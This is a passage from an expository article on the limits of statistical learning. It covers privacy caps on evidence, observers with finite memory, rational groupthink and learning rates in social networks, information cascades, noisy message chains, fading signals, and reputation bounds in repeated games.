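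The encyclopedia argues that the condition on γ is no real restriction, since an observer can merge an outcome whose evidence is too strong with another outcome. But merging loses information. If γ were 0.001 for the leak detector, a ring would violate the condition, and merging it with silence, the only other outcome, would leave no evidence at all. The operator can avoid this by setting γ to 0.00001. The theorem then guarantees a 95% chance of favoring a leak by 16 to 1 only after about 2,380 periods, although 29 periods are enough in practice.

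### Privacy as a deliberate cap

Some designers impose a cap on purpose, to limit what anyone can infer about a person from a survey answer about drug use or a phone's report of its owner's habits. *Local differential privacy* requires each person to randomize an answer before sending it, so that no possible report is more than exp(ε) times as probable for one true answer as for another. The report is then an observation with cap B = ε for any two hypotheses about that person.

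The oldest method is randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. To satisfy the condition for a yes-or-no question, the respondent reports the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. With ε = 1.099, the report is true three times out of four. No other method with the same ε reveals more about that respondent's answer.

The evidence from several reports by the same person adds up, so 100 reports with ε = 0.1 can reveal up to 10 nats. On average they reveal at most 100 × 0.1 · tanh(0.05) = 0.5 nats, and by Hoeffding's inequality the total exceeds about 4.2 nats less than once in 1,000 cases. Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan introduced a rule of this kind in 2010, which lets designers permit many more reports than adding up the caps would.

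Researchers usually want to learn about a population, and the cap on that kind of evidence is lower still. Suppose true answers follow distribution P or Q, and v is the total variation distance between them. For a given report y, let m be its smallest probability over all true answers, so that its probability for any answer lies between m and e^ε · m. Moving from Q to P shifts a share v of the population from some answers to others, and this raises the probability of y by at most v(e^ε − 1)m. Since y has probability at least m under Q, the likelihood ratio of a report is at most 1 + v(e^ε − 1). The same holds with P and Q exchanged, so reports have a cap of

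b = ln(1 + v(e^ε − 1)),

and each report carries at most b · tanh(b/2) nats on average, which is less than v²(e^ε − 1)²/2.

John Duchi, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright proved a bound of this form in 2013. In their version, the divergences of the reports in the two directions add up to at most

min(4, e^(2ε)) · (e^ε − 1)² · v².

The straight-line argument shows that the factor min(4, e^(2ε)) is unnecessary. Both versions of the bound imply that when ε is small, the number of people needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(ε²v²). Without privacy, the number needed is of order 1/H², where H is the Hellinger distance, and this number can be much smaller.

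The following numbers of respondents give a 1% chance of a mistake at even prior odds. Each respondent holds one observation from the source and reports it by randomized response.

| Source | No privacy | ε = 1.099 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signal | 19 | 85 | 8,670 |
| Parasite test | 77 | 6,700 | 870,000 |
| Weak signal | 2,160 | 8,650 | 870,000 |

Randomizing the results removes most or all of the parasite test's advantage over the weak signal, because a positive result is no longer conclusive. Under strict privacy only the total variation distance matters, and it is 0.05 for both sources.

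In 2014 Peter Kairouz, Sewoong Oh and Pramod Viswanath found that for small ε the best report is a single randomized bit indicating which hypothesis makes the true answer more probable, and for large ε it is randomized response over all the possible answers. In 2022 Shahab Asoodeh and Huanyu Zhang showed that the divergence of the reports is at most tanh²(ε/2) times the divergence of the true answers. If the true answers are strong signals and ε = 1.099, each report carries 0.128 nats. Asoodeh and Zhang's bound is 0.137, the straight-line bound is 0.231, and the 2013 bound is 2. The bounds based on total variation are still useful for the parasite test, where one divergence is infinite.

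### Observers with little memory

So far the observer has been able to store the running total exactly. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, studied an observer whose memory can take only m values, or states. After each observation, the observer moves to a new state that depends only on the old state and the observation. The rule may involve coin tosses, but it must be the same in every period. Hellman and Cover found the lowest error probability that such an observer can approach in the long run. With even prior odds and extreme log-likelihood ratios of B and −B, it is

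1/(1 + exp(B(m − 1))).

For the strong signal, this floor is 25% with two states, 10% with three and 1.2% with five. The formula is the simple limit with m − 1 in place of t, so an observer with m states and unlimited time does no better than the simple limit allows after m − 1 observations. With weak signals, an observer needs 47 states to get below 1%.

*Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes the rule that approaches the floor, a *saturable counter*. Its states are numbered 1 to m. The observer moves up one state after the observation that most favors P, down one after the observation that most favors Q, and ignores everything else. At either end, a contrary observation moves the observer back only with a small probability.

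With three states and strong signals, suppose P is true and the observer leaves an end state after a contrary signal with probability κ. In the long run, moves between neighbouring states are equally frequent in both directions, so the shares of time spent in states 1, 2 and 3 are in the ratio 1 : 3κ : 9. If the observer guesses at random in the middle state, the error probability is 19.2% when the observer always leaves (κ = 1), 11.2% when κ = 0.1 and 10.1% when κ = 0.01. But a smaller κ also means a longer delay in leaving the wrong end state, which averages 133 periods when κ = 0.01.

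No rule can go below the floor, because limited memory also limits how differently the two hypotheses can affect the observer. Each state has a ratio, the long-run share of time the observer spends in it under P divided by the share under Q. Hellman and Cover proved that this ratio differs by a factor of at most exp(2B(m − 1)) between any two states. If the observer errs with probability δ under each hypothesis, the ratio is (1 − δ)/δ for the states that lead to choosing P, taken together, and δ/(1 − δ) for the others, taken together. These differ by a factor of ((1 − δ)/δ)², which can be at most exp(2B(m − 1)), and solving for δ gives the floor.

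The floor depends only on the most extreme likelihood ratios, not on how often they occur. The rare alarm therefore suits an observer with little memory and plenty of time. With two states, its floor is 2.9%, compared with 25% for the strong signal. The observer can approach 2.9% by switching to P after every ring and, when in P, returning to Q with probability about 1 in 300 after each silent period.

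Unequal priors can make a small memory useless. If the prior odds are 9 to 1 and the signals are strong, the best two-state rule errs 10% of the time, the same as a rule that ignores the signals. A third state reduces the error to 5.5%.

Coin tosses can save a lot of memory in these rules. Without them, an observer of the rare alarm has to count silent periods to forget a ring gradually. One such rule chooses P if the alarm has sounded in the last 28 periods, and it needs 29 states to match the 2.9% that two states achieve with coin tosses. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that for any memory size m, there are problems in which every m-state rule without coin tosses is almost as bad as guessing, while a two-state rule with them is almost always right.

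Hellman (1972) found in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* that, for any given problem, a fixed number of extra bits of memory makes up for the lack of coin tosses, however large the memory already is. Each bit doubles the number of states, so the difference per state can still be large. The survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) uses the term "randomized error exponent" for the rate at which the floor falls as states are added, which here is B. According to *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2020), the rate without coin tosses can be smaller by an arbitrarily large factor.

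Managoli and Prabhakaran let an adversary choose the distribution of each observation from a set that depends on which hypothesis is true. The adversary sees all earlier observations and the observer's past states. They found that their rule with m + 1 states does at least as well as the best possible rule with m states. As the number of states grows, the error falls at the rate for the pair of distributions, one from each set, that is hardest to tell apart.

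The floor on the error disappears if the rule may change from period to period, because the observer can then use the time as additional memory. Managoli and Prabhakaran note that three states are then enough to make the error arbitrarily small. *On Learning with Finite Memory* (Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis, 2012) studies a similar case, in which each decision depends on one new capped signal and the last K decisions. No rule can make the probability of a correct decision approach 1 if K is 1, but a fairly elaborate rule can if K is 2 or more.

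Even then, the decisions cannot be certain to settle on the truth. If they were, some particular sequence of decisions that ends in P forever would have positive probability when P is true. The chances of departing from that sequence in each period would then have a finite sum. Because the likelihood ratios are capped, each of these chances is at most exp(B) times as large when Q is true, so their sum is still finite. The same sequence would therefore have positive probability under Q, and the decisions would sometimes settle on P when Q is true. The argument does not depend on K, so it also applies to someone who remembers every past decision but none of the signals behind them.

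## Learning from other people's actions

The shopkeepers who judge demand by their own customers' inquiries can also see the prices other shops charge, but not how many inquiries those shops receive. Economists model this kind of learning with n people who face the same two hypotheses. In each period, every person receives a private signal, chooses P or Q, and then sees what the others chose. The signals are i.i.d. across people and periods. Each person's payoff depends only on their own action and on which hypothesis is true, so other people's actions matter only as evidence.

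Economists call learning only from one's own signals *autarky*. In autarky, the probability of a mistake falls at a rate equal to the Chernoff information C. If n people pool their signals, each of them sees n signals per period, so the rate is nC. When signals are strong, ten people who pool them bring the chance of a mistake below 1% in two periods, while one person alone needs 19. People who see each other's actions but not each other's signals cannot learn faster than the pooled rate, and in large groups they learn much more slowly.

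### How a wrong consensus survives

Suppose ten people start at even odds, receive strong signals, and stay with the majority when the evidence is balanced. P is true, but in the first period seven of the ten signals point to Q, which happens 0.3% of the time. Everyone acts on their own signal, so the actions reveal all ten signals. The four extra signals for Q are worth 4.39 nats, or odds of 81 to 1, so all ten people choose Q in period 2.

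By period 5, each person has four new signals. Even if all four point to P, they only cancel the evidence from the first period. Everyone therefore chooses Q in periods 2 to 5 whatever their new signals are, and these 40 actions carry no information. In period 6, a person whose five new signals all point to P switches to P. If P is true, each person has a 23.7% chance of getting five such signals, so the probability that at least one of the ten switches is 93%. If Q is true, that probability is 1%.

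If nobody switches in period 6, each person takes this as evidence for Q. The other nine people's choices add 2.43 nats, bringing the evidence for Q from other people's actions to 6.82 nats. A person now needs a surplus of seven new signals for P to outweigh it, which nobody who stayed with Q in period 6 can have before period 10.

Everyone in this group reasons well, but the longer a wrong consensus lasts, the more private evidence is needed to break it. Harel and colleagues call this *rational groupthink* and use it to derive an upper bound on the speed of learning.

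### The ceiling when everyone sees everyone

Harel and colleagues assume that people are *myopic*, meaning that each chooses the action that is best for the current period. Suppose P is true and everyone has chosen Q so far. Call the running total of evidence from a person's own signals their *private total*. The argument has four steps:

1. **The threshold.** A higher private total favors P, so a person keeps choosing Q as long as their private total is at or below some threshold. The threshold changes over time but is the same for everyone. The consensus on Q therefore lasts until period t exactly when every private total has stayed below the threshold in every period. Given the true hypothesis, the n private totals are independent, so the probability of this event is a product of n equal factors.
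2. **The evidence in one person's conformity.** When Q is true, a private total has a positive chance of never crossing the threshold. When P is true, the chance of staying below it falls exponentially. If the threshold is close to qt after t periods, the rate is D(M||P), where M is the tilted distribution whose average step is q. Each person's conformity is therefore worth about D(M||P) nats per period in favor of Q.
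3. **The slope of the threshold.** A person sees n − 1 others conform and breaks with the consensus only if their private total outweighs that evidence. Hence q = (n − 1) · D(M||P). If the threshold were higher, conformity would be weaker evidence and would justify only a lower threshold. If it were lower, conformity would be stronger evidence and would justify a higher one. Only one slope is consistent.
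4. **The probability of the consensus.** All n people conform with a probability that falls at rate n · D(M||P). Everyone is making a mistake whenever this happens, so nobody's probability of a mistake can fall faster.

The average step under M is also equal to D(M||Q) − D(M||P). Combining this with the slope in step 3 gives

D(M||Q) = n · D(M||P).

The ceiling is therefore D(M||Q), where M is the distribution on the path from Q to P whose divergence from Q is n times its divergence from P. For one person, M is the halfway distribution and the ceiling is C. As n grows, M moves towards P and the ceiling approaches D(P||Q) without reaching it. When Q is true, the limit is D(Q||P) by the same argument. So however large the group, the overall probability of a mistake cannot fall at a rate above the smaller of the two divergences.

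Normal signals make the formula explicit, because their divergence is proportional to the square of the distance between the means. Place the mean of M a fraction u of the way from Q's mean to P's. Then D(M||Q) = u²D and D(M||P) = (1 − u)²D, and the condition u² = n(1 − u)² gives u = √n/(1 + √n). Since D = 4C for normal signals, the ceiling is

4C · n/(1 + √n)².

Harel and colleagues write the same quantity as 4C · (n − √n)²/(n − 1)².

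| People | Ceiling, relative to autarky | Pooled signals, relative to autarky | Private evidence needed to break a consensus, as a share of the typical private total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1.37 | 2 | 17% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 4 | 33% |
| 10 | 2.31 | 10 | 52% |
| 100 | 3.31 | 100 | 82% |
| limit | 4 | unlimited | 100% |

As Harel and colleagues put it, with normal signals four people who see each other's signals eventually learn faster than a group of any size whose members see only actions. The numbers are similar for strong signals. When members see only actions, the ceiling on the learning rate is 0.197 for two people and 0.328 for ten, or 1.37 and 2.28 times the rate of one person alone. As the group grows, the ceiling approaches 0.549, or 3.82 times that rate. When the two divergences differ, the ceiling can be much lower relative to that rate. For the leak detector, the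 smaller divergence is 0.105 and C is 0.074, so no group of operators who watch each other act can learn more than about 1.4 times as fast as one operator alone.

A lone observer who chooses the wrong hypothesis has seen evidence that favors it or is balanced. In groupthink, every person's own signals eventually favor the truth. For ten people with strong signals, M is a source that points to P 63% of the time. If a wrong consensus on Q has lasted 50 periods, each person's own signals typically favor P by nearly 15 nats, or odds of more than a million to one, yet each still chooses Q. A wrong consensus that lasts this long is extremely rare, but the rate at which mistakes disappear depends on how rare it is.

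### The first few periods

The ceiling limits only the long-run rate of learning. If 1,000 people receive strong signals and see each other's first actions, they effectively pool 1,000 signals. The chance that the majority is wrong is below 1 in 10⁶², and a lone observer would need about 1,000 periods to do as well. Adding people whose signals are equally good therefore reduces the error a great deal at once, and only the later improvement is slow.

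To separate the two effects, Harel and colleagues kept the group's total information fixed. They gave each of n people a normal signal in every period, with variance n and a mean of 1 under one hypothesis and −1 under the other, so that the group's signals in one period together carry as much information as a single signal with variance 1. As n grows, the probability that everyone follows the first-period majority through any given period t tends to 1. That majority is right about 79% of the time in the limit, so the group's accuracy stays near 79% for any given number of periods if the group is large enough. If the members pooled their signals, they would be right 84% of the time after one period and 99.9% after ten.

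### Networks and patient people

In most groups people see only a few others, and they may also care about the future. A patient person might choose an action that looks wrong now in order to draw informative responses from others later. In the model of Huang and colleagues, people observe their neighbors on a *strongly connected* network, in which a chain of observation leads from each person to every other, and they discount future payoffs by a factor δ per period. The signals have a cap B. In every equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone), the speed of learning is at most 2B, whatever the size and shape of the network.

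The proof first shows that everyone learns at the same speed. Anyone who sees a neighbor can copy the neighbor's last action forever, so in equilibrium their expected loss is at most 1/(1 − δ) times the neighbor's loss one period earlier. Because this factor is constant, it doesn't affect the rate, and each person learns at least as fast as any neighbor they see. Chains of observation link every two people in both directions, so all the speeds are equal.

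Suppose that this common speed r were greater than 2B. An outsider who saw only one person's actions and those of their neighbors could make decisions as good as that person's, so the outsider's evidence for the truth would grow by at least r nats per period. After t periods, the person's private signals could differ from what the outsider had inferred about them by at most 2Bt nats, because the signals carry at most Bt nats and the outsider may have inferred up to Bt nats in the opposite direction from the person's actions. The outsider's evidence would therefore eventually outweigh any private signals. People would then stop using their signals, so their actions would reveal nothing new and the outsider's evidence would stop growing, which contradicts the assumption.

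The group's learning problem remains even when people are patient. Once a person's belief in one hypothesis exceeds c/(c + 1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor and c depends only on the payoffs, deliberately choosing the action that seems wrong reduces their payoff by more than any later information could add. Everyone's belief eventually passes this level.

The bound describes the long run, so Huang and colleagues also calculated exact error probabilities for the first ten periods on a line, where each person sees the neighbor on either side. They assumed myopic people, even prior odds and binary signals. By period ten, 100 signals can affect one person's choice, which makes about 10³⁰ combinations. They avoided listing these by using the fact that, given the truth and a person's own actions, the actions of the left-hand and right-hand neighbors are independent. The error fell roughly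 exponentially from the first few periods. At each signal accuracy they tried, from 0.6 to 0.9, people on the line did worse in every period than if they had seen the signals of the two nearest people on each side. The result covers one simple network, and Huang and colleagues do not know how long patient people take to approach the long-run behavior.

If a network is not strongly connected, some people in it can learn much faster. In a star, where one person at the center sees everyone and the others see nobody, the center's learning rate grows in proportion to the number of people, while everyone else learns at rate C. But every finite network contains a strongly connected group whose members see nobody outside it, so someone always learns at a rate of at most 2B.

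### A ceiling for any strategies

Brandl shows that a planner could not cure these failures by telling people how to act, so selfish behavior does not cause them. On any network, and with any strategies the planner assigns, at least one person learns no faster than the smaller of D(P||Q) and D(Q||P), the same limit that Harel and colleagues found for large myopic groups. The result holds even if people's signals are correlated within a period, as long as the signals are bounded and no combination of them rules out either hypothesis. With more than two hypotheses, the pair that is hardest to tell apart sets the limit.

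The planner faces a conflict between accuracy and communication. To make mistakes rare when Q is true, people must go along with a consensus on Q even when their own signals disagree. But if they go along too readily, a consensus on Q may last forever when P is true.

Brandl makes the conflict precise in a simpler theorem, which assumes that signals are independent across people and gives a looser upper bound of 2B on the learning rate. Suppose everyone learned at rate 2B + 2ε, for some positive ε.

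1. When Q is true, the probabilities of all future mistakes have a finite sum. For some late period t₀ and some record of actions up to t₀, everyone then chooses Q in every later period with probability at least ½.
2. Call the first departure from this run of Qs a defection. As long as the others choose Q, a person's decision to defect depends only on that person's own signals. The others conform with probability at least ½, independently of those signals, and a defection is a mistake. The signal records that would make a person defect in period t therefore have a total probability of at most 2 · exp(−(2B + ε)t) under Q.
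3. Under P, these records are at most exp(2Bt) times as probable. One factor of exp(Bt) comes from the signals themselves. The other allows for the fact that the person's early signals must fit the actions up to t₀. The probability of defecting in period t is therefore at most 2 · exp(−εt) under P.
4. If t₀ is late enough, these probabilities add up to less than ½ over all people and all later periods. When P is true, there is then a positive probability that nobody ever defects and everyone chooses Q forever. But then their probability of a mistake does not fall to zero, which contradicts the assumption.

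The sharper theorem uses the evidence that t signals typically carry instead of the most they can carry. When P is true, a private total usually stays close to its average path, which rises by D(P||Q) per period. Brandl counts only the records that stay near this path. These records are about exp(D(P||Q) · t) times as likely under P as under Q, so D(P||Q) replaces 2B.

### Strategies that approach the ceiling

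With enough people, a planner can get as close to this ceiling as desired, provided that people's signals are independent and the network is strongly connected. If everyone sees everyone else's actions, each person chooses a hypothesis when their private total is close to what they would expect under it, and otherwise copies the most popular action of the previous period.

With strong signals, for example, people might act on their own signals when at least 60% of those signals point the same way, and otherwise copy the majority's action from the previous period. The chance that at least 60% of a person's signals point to the false hypothesis falls at rate 0.274. Copying the majority leads to a mistake only if, for at least half the group, fewer than 60% of their signals pointed to the truth in the previous period. For each person, the chance of this falls at rate 0.054, so for n people the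 chance of a majority error falls at a rate of at least 0.054 · n/2. With eleven people, this rate exceeds 0.274, and everyone learns 1.9 times as fast as in autarky. Raising the threshold to 70% gives a rate of 0.446, or 3.1 times the autarky rate, but Brandl's bound then requires 140 people.

On other networks, the planner has people pass on earlier votes by copying them in the periods between votes. Copying adds a fixed delay, which does not lower the long-run rate of learning.

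Selfish people would not follow the rule, because in a large group anyone could do better by always copying the majority. If everyone did that, the majority would stop reflecting new signals.

The ceilings differ most when signals are weak. The table gives rates per period for binary signals:

| Accuracy of the signal | Autarky | Ceiling for ten myopic people who all see each other (Harel and colleagues) | Ceiling for the slowest person under any strategies (Brandl) | Ceiling in equilibrium on any connected network (Huang and colleagues) | Ten people with pooled signals |
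|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | 0.00125 | 0.0029 | 0.0050 | 0.200 | 0.0125 |
| 0.75 | 0.144 | 0.328 | 0.549 | 2.20 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | 1.13 | 1.76 | 4.39 | 5.11 |

When signals have an accuracy of 0.9, Huang and colleagues' upper bound implies that 1,000 people on a network learn no faster than ten people who share their signals. Brandl's bound is 3.4 times the rate of one person learning alone (the solo rate), so the 1,000 learn no faster than four people who share their signals. For the weak signal, Huang and colleagues' bound is 160 times the solo rate and Brandl's is four times the solo rate.

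Brandl's theorem bounds only the slowest person's learning rate. If half the group always act on their latest signal, the other half can read those signals and learn at rate nC/2, but the first half never learn. In equilibrium, everyone on a strongly connected network learns at the same rate, so the bound applies to everyone.

The theorem also depends on each hypothesis having exactly one best action. If two actions were equally good under P and two others equally good under Q, people could always take an action they thought best and use the choice between the two equally good ones to reveal their latest signal. They would then learn as fast as if the signals were public. If people see their neighbors' signals as well as their actions, and signals are independent, the speed of learning in equilibrium is at most the same divergence multiplied by the size of the largest neighborhood.

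### Does any group beat a lone observer?

All of these are upper limits. In equilibrium nobody learns more slowly than in autarky, but neither Huang and colleagues nor Brandl could prove that anyone learns faster. Huang and colleagues note that this is unknown even for two myopic people who watch each other. They also left open whether a planner could do better than autarky, which Brandl's strategies later settled. Brandl's 2025 paper still lists as open whether any network has an equilibrium in which everyone learns faster than in autarky.

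Harel and colleagues conjectured that people would learn faster if they trusted their own signals more than they should, because their actions would then reveal more. Brandl reports that Itai Arieli and colleagues found such an effect among people who act only once, as long as the bias is mild. Another possible remedy, which Brandl suggests, is a mediator who lets people see more of the others' actions as a reward for breaking a consensus.

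The proofs of Huang and colleagues and of Brandl also leave out signals whose log-likelihood ratio is unbounded, such as normal signals. Harel and colleagues' proof covers normal signals, but only for myopic people who all see each other's actions. Huang and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit on the speed of learning holds on every connected network, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence in place of the largest log-likelihood ratio.

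### People who act only once

A wrong consensus eventually breaks if people keep receiving signals, but it may last if they act one after another and each gets a single signal. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, explain the problem using an example of three people who see all earlier actions.

Ann follows her own signal. Bob can infer her signal from her action. He makes the same choice if his signal agrees with hers and tosses a coin if it does not. If Ann and Bob both choose Q, the odds are 4.2 to 1 in favor of Q when the signals are strong. Even if Carol's own signal favors P, the odds are still 1.4 to 1 in favor of Q, so she chooses Q whatever she sees. Others therefore learn nothing from her action, and everyone after her faces the same decision. This is an *information cascade*. If Ann and Bob choose differently, their actions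 cancel out and Carol is in the same position as Ann was.

With strong signals, each successive pair of people starts a cascade with probability 81% if none has started yet, and the cascade that eventually forms is on the wrong hypothesis 19.2% of the time. A person with one signal and nobody to watch errs 25% of the time, so even an endless line of predecessors lowers the error rate by only 5.8 percentage points. With weak signals, the cascade is wrong 46.7% of the time and a person alone errs 47.5% of the time. Cascades are also fragile, because the public odds stay at 4.2 to 1 however many people join. A single strong signal against the cascade, if everyone could see it, would make the next person's private signal matter again.

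If private signals can be arbitrarily strong, cascades of this kind cannot last forever on the wrong hypothesis, because someone eventually receives a signal that outweighs the public evidence. People then learn the truth, but slowly. In *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017) proved that the public evidence always grows more slowly than in proportion to the number of people, so the probability of a mistake falls more slowly than any exponential.

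Agreement becomes less informative as the public evidence grows. Suppose this evidence is x nats in favor of P and the next person also chooses P. Their choice is informative only because they might have chosen Q. When x is large, the evidence it adds, in nats, is about equal to the probability, if Q were true, of a private signal strong enough to outweigh x. This probability shrinks as x grows.

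Normally distributed signals are rarely very strong. If their means are 1 and −1 and the standard deviation is 1, the public evidence after t people is close to 2.83 · √(ln t) nats in the long run. This formula gives about 7.4 nats after 1,000 people and 10.5 after a million, whereas observing the signals directly would give 2 nats per person on average. The probability of a mistake falls no faster than roughly 1/t, and the expected time until the last mistake is infinite. If strong signals are common enough, that expected time is finite, and for some signal distributions the public evidence can grow almost in proportion to t.

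### Sharing beliefs instead of actions

An action reveals little of what a person knows, since log-odds of 0.1 and 10 can lead to the same choice. Engineers who design sensor networks usually let the sensors exchange beliefs instead. In one common method, each sensor adds the log-likelihood ratio of its new signal to its log-odds, then replaces the result with a weighted average of its neighbors' log-odds. If signals are independent and the weights give every sensor equal influence in the long run, each sensor's probability of a mistake falls at the rate for pooled signals, which is nC for n identical sensors with Chernoff information C.

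Scala, Carpentiero and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning*, found that a sensor's error probability can remain higher than that of a central office with all the data, even when both fall at the same exponential rate. They give an exact formula for the ratio between the two when the signals are normal. For example, suppose two sensors take readings whose means under P and Q are one standard deviation apart, and each gives the other's log-odds a weight of 10%. Each sensor's error probability settles at 1.56 times the central office's, because each gives too little weight to the other's most recent readings. If each sensor weights both log-odds equally, there is no gap.

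The prior can cause a larger loss. If ten sensors all start from accurate prior odds of 9 to 1 and average with equal weights, the averaging divides the evidence from the signals by ten but leaves the prior unchanged. Each sensor in effect counts the prior ten times, and its error probability is nearly 10,000 times the pooled one. A designer can avoid this by multiplying each new log-likelihood ratio by ten before averaging. Both losses amount to short delays. With the same readings, the first is about two periods and the second about seven.

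Scala and colleagues also warn against judging such methods by how fast the belief in a false hypothesis vanishes. If every sensor squared its odds before announcing them, that belief would vanish twice as fast, but the sensors would make the same decisions and so the same mistakes.

### Messages that change on the way

Beliefs and signals may also reach a person through a chain of others who sometimes get them wrong. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) studies a yes-or-no message that may flip at each step, starting with the original source's own observation. If the message flips with probability 10% in either direction at each step, it matches the truth after T steps with probability ½ · (1 + 0.8ᵀ). It is about as good as a strong signal after three steps and about as good as a weak one after thirteen. A receiver with even prior odds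 who wants a 1% chance of a mistake needs about 19 independent messages after three steps and about 1,800 after thirteen. In long chains, each additional step raises the number needed by about 56%, and by more if some messages get lost.

With enough sources, a receiver who knows the flipping probabilities can learn the truth however many steps the messages have travelled, but a receiver who is slightly unsure of them cannot. Suppose the probabilities of flipping from P to Q and from Q to P at each step add up to 20% but may be unequal. As messages are passed on, the share that favor P drifts towards a level that depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. After thirteen steps, this share differs by only 5.5 percentage points depending on whether P or Q is true, and a small uncertainty about the ratio can hide that difference.

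A receiver who hears an unlimited number of such messages, 52% of them favoring P, still cannot tell whether P is true and flipping alone would have produced a share of 49%, or Q is true and flipping alone would have produced 55%. Jackson and colleagues prove that, if the receiver has any continuous spread of uncertainty about the ratio, their belief returns to the prior as the distance from the sources grows, however many sources there are. People close to the sources can still learn a great deal, so people who start with the same prior and reason correctly can disagree indefinitely.

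## Observations that change over time, depend on each other or are misread

The rates so far hold when every signal is an independent draw from the same distribution and the observer interprets it correctly. Many sources become less informative over time, produce signals that depend on earlier events, or behave differently from the observer's model of them. The observer can still keep a running total of evidence, but the total may stop growing or grow in favor of a false hypothesis.

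### Independent signals that fade

Suppose the signals are still independent, but the one in period t matches the truth with probability ½ + d_t, where d_t shrinks over time. The overlap of one such signal, Σ√(P(x)·Q(x)), is √(1 − 4d_t²). The overlaps of independent signals multiply, so let ρ be their product over all periods so far. By the Hellinger bounds, the probability of a mistake at even prior odds lies between ¼ρ² and ½ρ. Both ρ and the probability of a mistake therefore fall to zero exactly when the sum d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + … is infinite.

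This is a case of a theorem that the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948. Ritter (1979), in *On Kakutani's Dichotomy Theorem for Infinite Products of not Necessarily Independent Functions*, states it for general independent observations and extends it to some dependent ones. If no single observation can rule out a hypothesis, there are only two possibilities:

- The running total settles at a finite number, and the observer never becomes certain, even with infinitely many observations.
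- The running total grows without limit in favor of the truth, and the observer becomes certain in the long run.

With i.i.d. signals, the overlap is the same number below 1 in every period, so ρ always goes to zero and the observer always learns. Without independence, the observer may learn with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. For example, if a fair coin toss before the first period decides whether a source sends strong signals or pure noise, the observer becomes certain with probability 1/2.

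If d_t = 0.25/t, the first signal is strong, the second matches the truth with probability 0.625, and the hundredth with probability 0.5025. The squares of d_t have a finite sum, and ρ never falls below √(2/π) = 0.798. All the signals together carry 0.875 nats on average, less than two strong signals. With even prior odds, the observer's chance of a mistake is 25% after the first signal and never falls below 16%.

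If d_t = 0.4/√t instead, the squares are 0.16/t, and their sum grows without limit, but only about as fast as 0.16 · ln t. The observer learns the truth, but the probability of a mistake falls roughly as t^(−0.32), slower than any exponential.

| Signals so far | Accuracy of the latest signal | Chance of a mistake (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 50.4% | 0.45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.04% | 0.09% |

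In the long run, this observer needs nearly nine times as many signals to halve the chance of a mistake. If the source fades more slowly, the chance of a mistake falls faster than this but more slowly than in the i.i.d. case. For example, with d_t = 0.25/t^(1/4), it falls roughly like exp(−0.25√t).

### How much surprise a prior allows

The next signal may depend on the whole record so far, as when a firm adjusts its quality after reading its reviews. The overlaps then no longer multiply, but the chain rule for divergence still applies, and it limits how long an observer can keep making bad forecasts.

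Suppose P is true and the observer gives it a prior probability of π, spreading the rest over any number of rivals. Let R be the observer's overall forecast, which is the average of what all the hypotheses predict, weighted by their priors. P contributes at least its own share, so for every record

R(record) ≥ π · P(record).

The log-likelihood ratio of P over R is therefore at most ln(1/π) after any record, and so is its average, D(P||R). By the chain rule, D(P||R) over t periods is a sum with one term per period. Each term is the average divergence between the true distribution of the next signal and the observer's forecast of it. Call this the *expected surprise* of the period. Then

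total expected surprise, over all periods ≤ ln(1/π).

A prior of 1% on the truth allows a total surprise of 4.605 nats. That is enough for about 920 periods at 0.005 nats each, or for eight periods at the 0.549 nats of someone who expects strong signals for the wrong hypothesis. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, describe the prior on the truth as a "grain of truth" in the observer's beliefs.

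The bound does not require independent observations or a cap on likelihood ratios, and it holds for any rival hypotheses. However, it limits only forecast errors. The observer whose signals fade like 0.25/t soon forecasts their probabilities almost perfectly, because both hypotheses predict nearly even chances, but never finds out which hypothesis is true.

### What a reputation is worth

Game theorists use this bound to calculate how much a firm can gain from customers who think it might be honest. In Mailath and Samuelson's example, a firm meets a new customer each period. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer chooses a customized or a standard product. Each cell lists the firm's payoff first and the customer's second.

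| | Customized | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort always pays the firm one unit more in the current period, and customers want the customized product only if high effort is at least as likely as low. If the game is played once, the firm therefore chooses low effort and earns 1. Now suppose customers give a probability of π to the firm being a "committed" type that always makes a high effort. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed that an ordinary firm, if it is patient enough, then earns close to 2 per period in every equilibrium. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, used entropy techniques to derive explicit bounds on the payoff. The lower bound takes four steps:

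1. The ordinary firm can imitate the committed type by making a high effort in every period. In equilibrium it must earn at least as much as it would by doing so.
2. If it does, the signals follow the distribution that customers expect from the committed type, so their total expected surprise is at most ln(1/π).
3. A customer chooses the standard product only if they think high effort is no more likely than low. Their forecast is then off by at least some number of nats, ε.
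4. The expected number of periods with the standard product is therefore at most ln(1/π)/ε. Each of them costs the imitator 2 units, so if the firm discounts future payoffs by a factor δ per period, its average payoff is at least 2 − 2(1 − δ) · ln(1/π)/ε.

With a prior of 1%, the bound depends heavily on what customers can see:

| What customers see | ε (nats) | Standard purchases, at most | Payoff if δ = 0.999 | Payoff if δ = 0.9999 |
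|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past effort | 0.693 | 6.6 | at least 1.99 | at least 2.00 |
| Reviews that match effort two thirds of the time | 0.057 | 81 | at least 1.84 | at least 1.98 |
| Reviews that match effort 55% of the time | 0.005 | 920 | at least 0.16 | at least 1.82 |

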